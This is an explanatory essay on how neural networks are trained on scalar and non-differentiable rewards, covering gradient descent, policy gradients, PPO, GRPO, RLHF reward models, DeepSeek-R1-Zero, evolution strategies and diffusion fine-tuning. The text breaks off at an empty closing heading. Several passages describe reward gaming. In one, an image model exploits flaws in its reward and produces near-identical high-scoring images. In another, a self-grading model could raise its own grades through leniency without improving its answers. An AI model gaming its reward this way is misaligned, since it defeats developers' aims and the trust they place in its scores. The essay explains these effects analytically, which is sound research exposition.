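# Policy gradients, non-differentiable rewards and the need for a scalar objective in AI training

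## How networks are trained, and the claim that objectives must be scalar and differentiable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the search for good values. A computer measures how badly the network does on some examples, changes the parameters slightly to improve that measure, and repeats this many thousands of times. The standard procedure, gradient descent, requires the measure to be a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list of numbers, a ranking or a text. The measure must also be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the parameters change, so that the computer can calculate its slope.

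Many things people care about in a network's output, such as a person's rating of an answer or the result of running a program the network wrote, have no usable slope. Researchers still train networks on these scores, using policy-gradient methods like REINFORCE (1992) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017). This matters for an argument about ethics. Several writers trace the narrowness of AI objectives to the mathematics of training, because they think training needs a single number, usually a smooth one, and ethical value is not like that. Judging their argument requires knowing what each requirement is for and whether one can hold without the other.

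### Parameters, loss and gradient

The smallest possible network has one parameter, *w*, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by *w*. In this example, *w* starts at 1, and the training example has input 2 and correct output 6. The network therefore predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A loss function converts this error into a number for training to reduce. The squared loss is the square of the error, so here it is 16.

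The slope of this loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (prediction − correct output) × input, which here comes to 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the parameter:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as *w* nears 3, where the loss and its slope are both zero. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to *w* = 5.8 and raised the loss to 31.36.

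A real network has millions or billions of parameters, and the loss has a slope with respect to each. The list of these slopes is the gradient. *Automatic differentiation*, a guide to JAX, a software library that computes gradients, works through a case in which a model with four parameters learns to label four examples true or false. The loss over all four examples is 2.97, and the slopes are −0.43, −0.74, −1.26 and −0.69. All are negative, so the next step raises every parameter, the third one most. A gradient can contain any number of slopes, but they are all slopes of a single number, the loss. The reference page for JAX's gradient function says that the function being differentiated "should return a scalar", and rules out even a list with a single entry.

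When training uses many examples, the computer averages their losses, so the result is still one number. It then becomes useful to distinguish the loss from the objective. The loss is the quantity whose gradient a training step computes, while the objective is whatever the developers want the whole run to maximise or minimise, usually an average over many inputs and outputs. The two are the same in the example above, but they can differ.

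Scardapane's (2024) textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, defines a loss function as "a scalar, differentiable function" whose lower values go with better predictions, and shows what goes wrong when the loss isn't differentiable. Suppose a model has to sort items into two classes, +1 and −1, and the sign of its output is its decision. The obvious loss is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. If the correct class is +1 and the model outputs −0.8, the loss is 1. If a small change to the parameters moves the output to −0.79, the loss is still 1. The slope is zero, so gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. Practitioners therefore use a substitute such as the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the product of the correct class and the output, or zero if that is negative. The same small change lowers the hinge loss from 1.8 to 1.79, which gives gradient descent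 a nonzero slope to use. Scardapane sees a tension between a loss that captures what we mean by doing well and a loss that an optimiser can use.

The example also shows that "differentiable" is a slightly loose word for what gradient descent needs, which is a slope it can follow. The right-or-wrong loss has a derivative almost everywhere, but that derivative is zero. The absolute size of an error has no derivative at zero, but this does no harm in practice because training almost never lands exactly on that point.

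### Supplied answers and scored outputs

The examples so far are of supervised learning, which works wherever inputs come paired with correct outputs. Translation is one such case. The Canadian Parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, so its human translators routinely produce training pairs, as *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) points out. Language models get most of their training in a similar way, with the actual next word of a text as the correct answer. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. The loss is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and it changes smoothly in between.

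Developers then often fine-tune the model on chosen examples of good answers, using the same loss. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model trained to imitate examples will learn to write phishing emails as readily as useful tutorials, if those are in the examples. Any ethics in this kind of training comes from the choice of examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score for it, without being shown the correct output. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* describes a system that answers questions by turning them into formal queries that a computer can run. Correct answers are fairly easy to collect but correct queries are not, so the model has no example queries to imitate, as it would in supervised learning. Instead, it produces several candidate queries, the computer runs each one, and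 a program gives a high score to those whose results match the known answer.

In this kind of training, the model is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs or actions. The reward is the score for one output or action. In a task with several actions, such as a game, the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, and developers sometimes discount later rewards. If a game gives rewards of 0 for the first two moves and 1 for the third, the return is 1, or 0.81 if rewards are discounted by a tenth for each move of delay. When a language model gives a single answer and receives a single score, the return and the reward are the same. The evaluator, which judges the outputs or actions, may be a person, a program, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network that developers fit to human judgements so that it can predict scores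 for new outputs.

The squared loss is a known formula that can be differentiated with respect to the prediction. An evaluator provides no such formula. According to Heidelberg University, the reward may come from users, in which case nobody knows the function behind it, or from a measure such as BLEU, an automatic score for translations, which is not differentiable. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by working with the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own outputs.

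### The claim that the mathematics keeps objectives narrow

The claim is that AI objectives are narrow because training needs a scalar, differentiable loss, and ethics is neither scalar nor differentiable. Most writers rely on one half of this claim rather than stating it in full.

The claim that objectives must be scalar has more careful defenders than the claim that they must be differentiable. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which tries to compress a complex problem into "a singular scalar value". Goodman applies this to both supervised and reinforcement learning, and concludes that some human choices lie beyond AI because no number represents the values at stake. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) likewise finds difficulty wherever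 several independent objectives cannot be reduced to one another. Both objections, if they hold, apply equally to differentiable and non-differentiable objectives.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues a harmless-looking goal at the expense of everything else, as one case of a general difficulty in balancing several objectives. The traditional remedy is to add a weighted term to the loss for each objective. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, for example, require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of precedence. Under this approach, they would become three penalties in one sum. With weights of, say, 100, 10 and 1, eleven disobeyed orders would add more to the loss than one injured human, even though Asimov's laws put avoiding harm to humans before obedience.

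Critics differ on whether AI training needs a single number as its objective or uses one out of habit. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, asks why AI developers optimise values and answers "because the mathematics require it", but adds that the field inherited the approach from control theory, which deals with problems such as missile guidance. The field could abandon an inherited approach, but not a mathematical requirement. Bao and colleagues are closer to the second explanation when they call scalar reward a "practice" and describe a "scalar fallacy", the assumption that values add up and that a gain in one can compensate for a loss in another. So are Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), who object in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that many reward-based methods compress diverse moral considerations into one signal without making the compression explicit.

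The claim that objectives must be differentiable appears mostly as an assumption, often among people who are hopeful about machine ethics. O'Reilly's *On computational ethics* likens Jeremy Bentham's principle of the greatest happiness of the greatest number to an optimisation problem, in which one finds a utility function, applies it to every person, combines the results, and maximises the total by gradient ascent (gradient descent run uphill). The proposal is a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, but using gradient ascent assumes that total happiness is differentiable. Philosophical writing on machine ethics sometimes goes further and treats both hand-written moral rules and moral classifiers trained on examples as approximations of a differentiable function.

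That seems hasty. A rule such as "do not lie" is all or nothing, much like the right-or-wrong loss that gave gradient descent no slope to follow. The slopes in a trained moral classifier are those of the network's output with respect to its parameters, and they would exist even if morality itself did not vary smoothly with anything.

### Two properties, four combinations

Scalar and differentiable are independent properties. A measure of quality can have both, either or neither.

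| | Has a usable slope | Has no usable slope |
|---|---|---|
| **Single number** | The squared error of a prediction | Whether a piece of code passes a unit test |
| **Not a single number** | A vector of smooth scores, one for each quality | A written critique |

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. Its score is a scalar, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but it isn't differentiable, because changing one character of the code either leaves the score the same or flips it. A reader's star rating is also scalar but not differentiable.

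The vector of smooth scores has the opposite difficulty. Suppose a model with one parameter *w* has two smooth losses, (*w* − 1)² for politeness and (*w* − 3)² for frankness. At *w* = 0 both slopes are negative, so raising *w* reduces both losses. At *w* = 2 the slopes are 2 and −2, so lowering *w* helps politeness and raising it helps frankness. The slopes there don't determine which way to move *w* until someone decides how to trade off the two losses.

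A written critique, such as "the second paragraph overstates the evidence", contains no number and nothing to differentiate. Much moral criticism takes this form, which is presumably why the claim about ethics seems plausible at first. But the same critic could also give a mark out of ten, which would be a scalar but not differentiable. Whether that mark keeps enough of what the critic meant is a separate question from whether a network can learn from a mark that has no derivative.

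### Three candidate constraints

If AI objectives are narrow, the cause might be that they must be differentiable, in which case training should be missing the goals that have no usable gradient. If the cause is instead that objectives must be scalar, something should be lost wherever several values conflict, whether or not the scores are differentiable. A third possibility is that training needs an evaluator that is reliable and cheap enough to use at scale, and many ethical questions may not have one.

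Machine translation gives some idea of such a shortage. Serrano and colleagues point out that the results of human evaluation may depend on how the questions are worded, who the judges are, how well they know the languages, and whether they are paid. Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to speed up evaluation, and have argued ever since about how well automatic scores agree with human judgement. Training needs far more judgements than a research comparison does. If a run needed a million, at a minute each, one judge working 2,000 hours a year would take more than eight years.

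Cost is only part of the difficulty of specifying an objective. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues that moral learning requires a fairly clear idea of the performance measure beforehand, and that the difficulty lies more in justifying the moral assumptions built into that measure than in the computation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar point about human goals in general, which are hard to write down as a mathematical function. Developers therefore fit a reward model to people's feedback and train on that, but even one person rarely has a coherent set of preferences for the reward model to capture, and paying that person for more ratings would not make the ratings consistent.

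These explanations can all be partly true, and an ethical judgement may well involve all of them at once, so simpler cases are better for telling them apart. A unit test is quick to run, reliable and scalar, but not differentiable, so a network that learns from unit tests is evidence about differentiability alone. Training on two conflicting differentiable scores similarly isolates the question of whether the objective must be scalar. A kindness rating out of ten from a judge who is not fully trusted is already a single number, so if training on it goes wrong, the judge is at least as likely to be the cause as the mathematics.

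## What has to be differentiable in policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods follow the slope of the average reward, which can exist even when the reward itself has no usable slope. Suppose a policy writes programs that score 1 if they pass a unit test and 0 if they fail. If a small change to the policy's parameters raises the chance of a pass from 0.30 to 0.31, the average reward rises by the same amount, although each program still scores 1 or 0. The average changes smoothly because the policy's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. The practical problem is to estimate this slope using only sampled programs and their scores.

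### The score-function estimator

Write θ for the policy's parameters, π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, and R(y) for the reward of that output. The objective is the average reward, E[R(y)], where E stands for an average over outputs drawn from the policy. With Σ for a sum over every possible output and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, the derivation runs as follows:

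1. ∇E[R(y)] = ∇ Σ π(y) R(y), by the definition of an average.
2. = Σ R(y) ∇π(y), because R(y) is a fixed number for each output and only π(y) changes with θ.
3. = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y), because the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y).
4. = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)], because a sum weighted by π(y) is an average over the policy's outputs.

The logarithm makes sampling possible. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that without it, the sum is not an average over the policy's outputs, so samples from the policy cannot estimate it directly. A computer could not add up every term either, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. The average in the last line can be estimated from a manageable number of samples.

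To apply the formula, the computer samples an output, gets its score from the evaluator, and multiplies that score by ∇log π(y). None of these steps uses the slope of R. Ma writes in the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)* that the method requires being able to query the reward function, but not knowing its formula.

Policy-gradient training requires the log-probability of the sampled output to be differentiable in the model's parameters. For a language model, this is the sum of the log-probabilities of the output's tokens, which supervised training already differentiates. A policy-gradient step is therefore much like a supervised step on the model's own output, weighted by its score.

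Programmers usually implement policy gradients by defining a loss of −R(y) log π(y), holding R(y) constant, and letting standard software compute the gradient. Schulman, Heess and colleagues call this a surrogate loss in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. Training therefore needs a differentiable loss but not a differentiable reward.

The derivation requires the policy to choose its outputs at random, with probabilities that are differentiable in the parameters. Schulman and colleagues add that the probabilities need not vary smoothly from one output to another, so the outputs can be discrete items such as words.

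The set of possible outputs must also stay the same when the parameters change. Suppose a policy draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ, and the reward is the number itself. The average reward is θ/2, so its slope is 1/2. The probability density is 1/θ, and the slope of its logarithm is −1/θ. The policy-gradient formula multiplies this slope by the reward and averages the result, which gives −1/2 and would send training in the wrong direction. The formula is wrong here because it leaves out the effect of new outputs becoming possible as θ grows. This problem doesn't arise in language models because their last layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

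Finally, the reward can depend on the policy's parameters only through the choice of output. This holds when the evaluator is a person, a test program or a separate model with fixed parameters, but can fail when a model grades itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and passes a test with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). This function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the average reward is p. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, where p is 0.5.

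The estimator estimates that slope from single attempts. At θ = 0, the log-probability of a pass has slope 0.5 and the log-probability of a failure has slope −0.5. A pass therefore gives an estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a failure gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Each happens half the time, so the estimates average 0.25, which is the true slope, but each one is off by 0.25. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.0625.

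Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward removes the noise. A pass now gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a failure gives the same estimate, (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Failures, which contributed nothing before, now make the policy less likely to fail.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average gradient estimate. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if some outputs become more likely, others must become less likely, and the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. The baseline multiplies this average, so its contribution is also zero. It can differ between inputs, as long as it does not depend on the sampled output.

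The average reward is a perfect baseline only when p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the true slope is 0.09, and a baseline of 0.1 lowers the variance only from 0.0729 to 0.0576, while a baseline of 0.9 would remove it completely. This agrees with a formula from Schulman and colleagues, in which the best baseline for a single parameter is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared slope of its log-probability. In practice, developers mostly use an estimate of the ordinary average reward, which is easier to obtain and usually helps a good deal.

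### From REINFORCE to GRPO

The policy in this example is a simple case of the networks in Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams considered networks whose units produce random outputs and all receive the same reward. After each trial, every parameter changes according to the rule:

change = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × slope of the log-probability

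Williams called any algorithm of this form REINFORCE and proved that its average update never points in a direction that reduces expected reward. If all parameters share one learning rate, the average update is exactly that rate times the true gradient. The proof did not show how to choose a baseline, though researchers already believed that using a running average of earlier rewards worked better than using no baseline.

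Ma gives an example in which the return is either 1,001 or 998, and the corresponding log-probability slopes are *z* and −*z*. The raw estimates are 1,001*z* and −998*z*, which point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Subtracting a baseline of 1,000 from the returns changes the estimates to *z* and 2*z*. Both pairs average 1.5*z*, but the individual estimates are close to that average only with the baseline.

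The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. When a policy takes several actions, training can also credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. Many methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each point in an episode, and use its prediction as the baseline. Shen and colleagues explain that when the critic's predictions also replace rewards that have not yet arrived, the advantage estimates become less noisy, but errors in the critic can bias them. The critic is differentiable, but it learns from observed rewards and needs no derivative of the reward function.

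PPO deals with a different difficulty. Sampling is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch of outputs, but after the first step the policy that produced those outputs no longer exists. PPO therefore uses the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warns that maximising the ratio times the advantage without any limit would lead to excessively large changes. Its remedy is the following objective, which PPO averages over the sampled actions:

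min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit, where ε is a small number chosen by the developer. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 1. Raising the ratio increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the objective stays at 1.2 and its slope is zero. If the ratio has fallen to 0.5, the objective uses the unclipped value because it is smaller than the clipped one, so there is still a slope to bring the action's probability back up. For an action with a negative advantage, the slope is zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. All these slopes come from the policy's probabilities, since the advantage is treated as a constant.

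PPO normally needs a critic, which can be a second large network when the model being trained is a large language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*).

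If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which is then used in a clipped objective like PPO's. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective that training optimizes, but it does not require the reward to be differentiable.

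### Human ratings and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these methods to people's opinions of a model's answers. Asking a person to score every sampled answer would be far too slow. Developers usually start with a model already fine-tuned on good examples, have it produce two answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which is better. They then fit a reward model to these comparisons.

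The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score, *s*, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

probability that A beats B = sigmoid(*s*(A) − *s*(B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, so it is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to lower this loss over all the comparisons, raising the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. A suitable baseline removes this constant in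 the next stage, so it does no harm there.

Developers fit the reward model by ordinary supervised learning, using people's choices as the labels. The judgement behind those choices does not have to be differentiable. The loss is differentiable because the developers chose a smooth formula for the probability of each choice.

In the final stage, developers freeze the reward model, use it to score answers sampled from the policy, and pass the scores to PPO. Shen and colleagues trace the approach from work on text continuation and summarisation in 2019 and 2020 to the assistants of 2022, for which PPO became the standard optimiser.

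PPO treats the reward model as a black box, even though the reward model is a neural network and has gradients. Those gradients do not reach the policy's parameters because the policy produces text by choosing one token at a time. A small change to the parameters changes the probabilities of the tokens, but it cannot move a chosen token part of the way from "good" to "excellent". The reward model converts each token into a list of numbers, and software can compute how the score would change if those numbers moved slightly. However, the new numbers would usually not correspond to any token.

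*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) notes that discrete token choices prevent direct backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients backwards through a network. Some methods approximate the choice with a smooth mixture of tokens to use the reward's gradient, which may make their estimates less noisy. PPO needs only the score, so the same code works whether a reward model, a person or a program provides it.

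### Program outcomes and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In many tasks, a program can judge the output without a reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The tests check that the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. It usually has to pass every test to earn the reward, although some developers give partial credit. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Developers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards.

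DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed that such rewards could greatly improve a language model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained its base model with GRPO on rule-based rewards alone. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and gave the model no worked reasoning to imitate. One part of the reward was for accuracy, checked by matching answers or running code, and the other was for following the required format. None of these checks had a derivative. The model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to more than 70% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for secondary-school students.

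The model also had faults that its reward barely addressed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. A last round of reinforcement learning also used reward models for human preferences. DeepSeek dealt with these faults by adding examples and rewards, and did not have to make the original reward differentiable.

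Lambert describes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful models of this kind, and says the whole industry soon prioritized the method. A table in the same book lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone. Some of these models were trained without reinforcement learning, such as K2-V2, which used only supervised fine-tuning after its initial training. But several of the reports describe reinforcement learning at large scale. For example, the training of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ended with a run of nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs.

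### Hard cases

A policy that always gives its most probable answer has the same problem as the right-or-wrong loss, because a small change to its parameters usually changes neither the answer nor the reward. It makes no random choices that would smooth the average reward, so Ma restricts REINFORCE to randomised policies. The gradient also shrinks as a policy approaches certainty. In the sigmoid example, it falls from 0.25 at θ = 0 to about 0.000045 at θ = 10. Developers can still train with random sampling and switch to the most probable answer when people use the model.

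Policy-gradient training can make a policy less random. Ba and colleagues trained three language models with GRPO on school-level mathematics problems and tested each on six tasks. Training had concentrated probability on a narrower range of answers, so in 15 of the 18 comparisons the trained model was less likely than the original to produce at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts, although its accuracy on a single attempt usually rose.

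Policy-gradient training also gets no signal from a task when every sample scores 0. If a policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about 96% of groups of four contain no success. In GRPO, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is then zero, so there is no advantage to compute, while plain REINFORCE multiplies every slope by zero. GRPO also gets no signal when all four answers are right. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the gradient becomes very small when rewards hardly vary from their average, even if that average is far from the best possible.

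A differentiable reward would not necessarily help here, since it could also be flat around every output the policy produces. Training needs some variation in the scores, which developers can get by choosing easier problems, giving partial credit or starting from a more capable model. Lambert mentions evidence that this kind of training became practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that earlier models succeeded too rarely to learn much from their successes.

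The derivation itself needs a correction when a model judges its own outputs. The reward then depends directly on θ, and the gradient has two terms:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

Training usually drops the second term by treating the reward as a constant. *REAL* (2026) describes this as the standard assumption in training language models. Dropping the term can change the gradient. For example, suppose the policy chooses answer A with probability sigmoid(θ), and also grades A at sigmoid(θ) and every other answer at 0. At θ = 0 the full gradient is 0.25 and each term contributes half of it, so training without the second term would follow a gradient of only 0.125.

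The developers may want to drop the second term, because it raises the average grade by making the judge grade the same answer more generously, without improving the answer. But dropping it does not fully solve the problem, because the judge shares its parameters with the policy, and its standards can still shift as those parameters change.

The second term, the only one that requires a differentiable reward, is useful in some cases. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, a model writes out its reasoning, and its reward depends on the probability that the same model then gives to the known correct answer. The second term therefore trains the model to predict that answer, much as supervised learning would, and the method gives both terms equal weight. *REAL* also keeps both terms, for models that learn to predict scores. In both methods, the correct answer comes from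 outside the model, so the model can't earn a high reward through leniency alone.

### Evolution strategies

Policy gradients still require a derivative of the policy's log-probabilities, and so of the network that computes them. Evolution strategies remove this requirement by putting the randomness in the parameters. The computer makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores how well each copy performs. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that did well:

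new θ = old θ + step size × average of (normalised score × noise)

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive this rule from the score-function estimator. Here the sampled item is a whole set of parameters, and its probability comes from the bell-shaped distribution that generated the noise. The slope of that distribution's logarithm has a known formula, so the method doesn't have to differentiate anything inside the network.

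A network that outputs 1 when its parameter *w* is positive and 0 otherwise has no usable slope, and neither does a reward for outputting 1. But at *w* = 0, adding noise of +0.8 to *w* earns a reward and adding −0.8 does not, so the rule raises *w* even though each copy of the network is deterministic.

Sarkar and colleagues took this much further by training a small language model from scratch without derivatives, storing every parameter as an 8-bit integer, which can take only 256 values. The model's only nonlinearity came from capping numbers that exceeded the integer range. With 1,048,576 noisy copies per update, its test loss reached 3.40 bits per byte of text, better than the 3.58 of a Transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by ordinary gradient descent on batches of the same size. However, it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, which few developers would accept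 for pretraining.

Fine-tuning an already capable model seems to need far fewer copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter of seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per update. The task, Countdown, was to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each copy gave its most probable answer, so all the randomness came from the noise added to the parameters. The researchers gave every method the same number of training evaluations. They used the same settings for all the evolution-strategy runs, but tuned the settings for PPO and GRPO separately for each model.

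| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

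On average, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO. The smallest model almost never solved a problem at first, which left PPO and GRPO with few successes to reinforce. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the parameters directly may produce copies with abilities that would rarely appear in samples from the original model.

Evolution strategies' lead over GRPO has not held up well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on two models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. For Llama 3.2 1B on Countdown, evolution strategies scored 15.2%, close to the 16.8% in the earlier experiment, but GRPO scored 37.6%, compared with 13.0% earlier. The results for that model seem to differ mainly because of how well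 each team got GRPO to work. The more important result for differentiability is that evolution strategies usually scored within a few points of GRPO, even though only GRPO uses the network's gradients.

Abdi and colleagues also found that a model trained with evolution strategies lost about 10% of its accuracy on an older test of common sense, while a model trained with GRPO kept its accuracy. Ba and colleagues dispute that this is a general defect. In their runs, evolution strategies moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models largely kept their performance on other tasks. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, because that experiment used only 200 training examples.

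## What the learner loses when it receives only a number

Policy-gradient training can work with only a score, but it may need a great many samples because the score leaves out information that could have guided the update. If a picture gets 6 out of 10, the score doesn't show which change would have raised it to 7. If a program fails its tests, the 0 doesn't show which line was wrong. Software can sometimes compute the direction of improvement as the gradient of the reward, and an evaluator can sometimes explain the score with an error message or a critique. Training methods that use this extra information give some idea of how much the learner loses when it receives only a score.

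### Backpropagating through the reward

Suppose a policy produces a number, y, by adding random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to its only parameter, θ. The reward is −(y − 3)², which is highest when y is 3. At θ = 0, the slope of the average reward with respect to θ is 6. The score-function estimator has to infer this slope from the rewards for different values of y. But here the developers have a formula for the reward, so software can instead use the chain rule to backpropagate through it. Raising θ raises y by the same amount, and the slope of the reward with respect to y is −2(y − 3), so each sample gives −2(y − 3) as a direct estimate of the average reward's slope.

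Both estimates average 6, but the direct estimate has a variance of 4 and the score-function estimate has a variance of 82, even with the average reward as a baseline. The gap grows with the size of the output. If the policy produces 100 such numbers, each with its own parameter, and the reward is the sum of their scores, random variation in the other 99 numbers adds noise to the score-function estimate for each parameter, and its variance rises to 3,844. The variance of the direct estimate stays at 4 because the chain rule separates the effect of each number. Outputs can be much larger than 100 numbers; a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432.

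The direct method needs a differentiable reward, access to the code that computes it, and a differentiable path from the parameters to the output. Image generators often meet all three conditions. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over dozens of steps, and each step's output is a differentiable function of the previous step's output. The reward is often a neural network, so it is differentiable too.

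In 2023, researchers tried both approaches on diffusion models. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, by Black, Janner and colleagues, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action and applies policy gradients to the score of the finished image. DDPO works with any reward, including the size of the compressed image file. Another of its rewards came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings to score images from 1 to 10.

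*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates the gradient of the score through the denoising steps. With the names of 45 common animals as prompts, DRaFT raised the aesthetics score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4.

Clark and colleagues got the best return on computing by backpropagating through the last step alone instead of computing the complete gradient. This still changes the whole process, because the model uses the same parameters at every step. When they went back through more steps, the gradients exploded, and results got worse beyond 10. Backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of all the steps it passes through, so if each of 50 steps enlarged the gradient by a fifth, the result would be about 9,100 times too large.

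Training with DRaFT also exposed flaws in the reward. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-scoring images regardless of the random starting noise. An exact slope can't correct a flawed reward, and it may lead the model to exploit the flaw sooner. Clark and colleagues see some advantage in this, since developers can start fixing the flaws sooner if they find them quickly.

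Making a reward differentiable can also change what it measures. Standard JPEG compression isn't differentiable, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and rewarded images that changed little when it compressed and restored them. This produced simple pictures with plain backgrounds, much as intended, but the reward no longer measured file size, which DDPO had reduced directly.

Later image work has mostly kept the speed and tried to control the side effects. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) describes two such methods. DRTune made training the early denoising steps more efficient by blocking part of the gradient and updating only some of the steps. LaSRO trains a differentiable substitute for the reward, for generators that finish an image in one or two steps and on which standard reinforcement learning fails. The survey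 still lists over-optimisation, meaning high scores for worse images, as a risk of using the reward's gradient. Of the several remedies Clark and colleagues had tried, the best was to scale down the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model.

### When the exact gradient misleads

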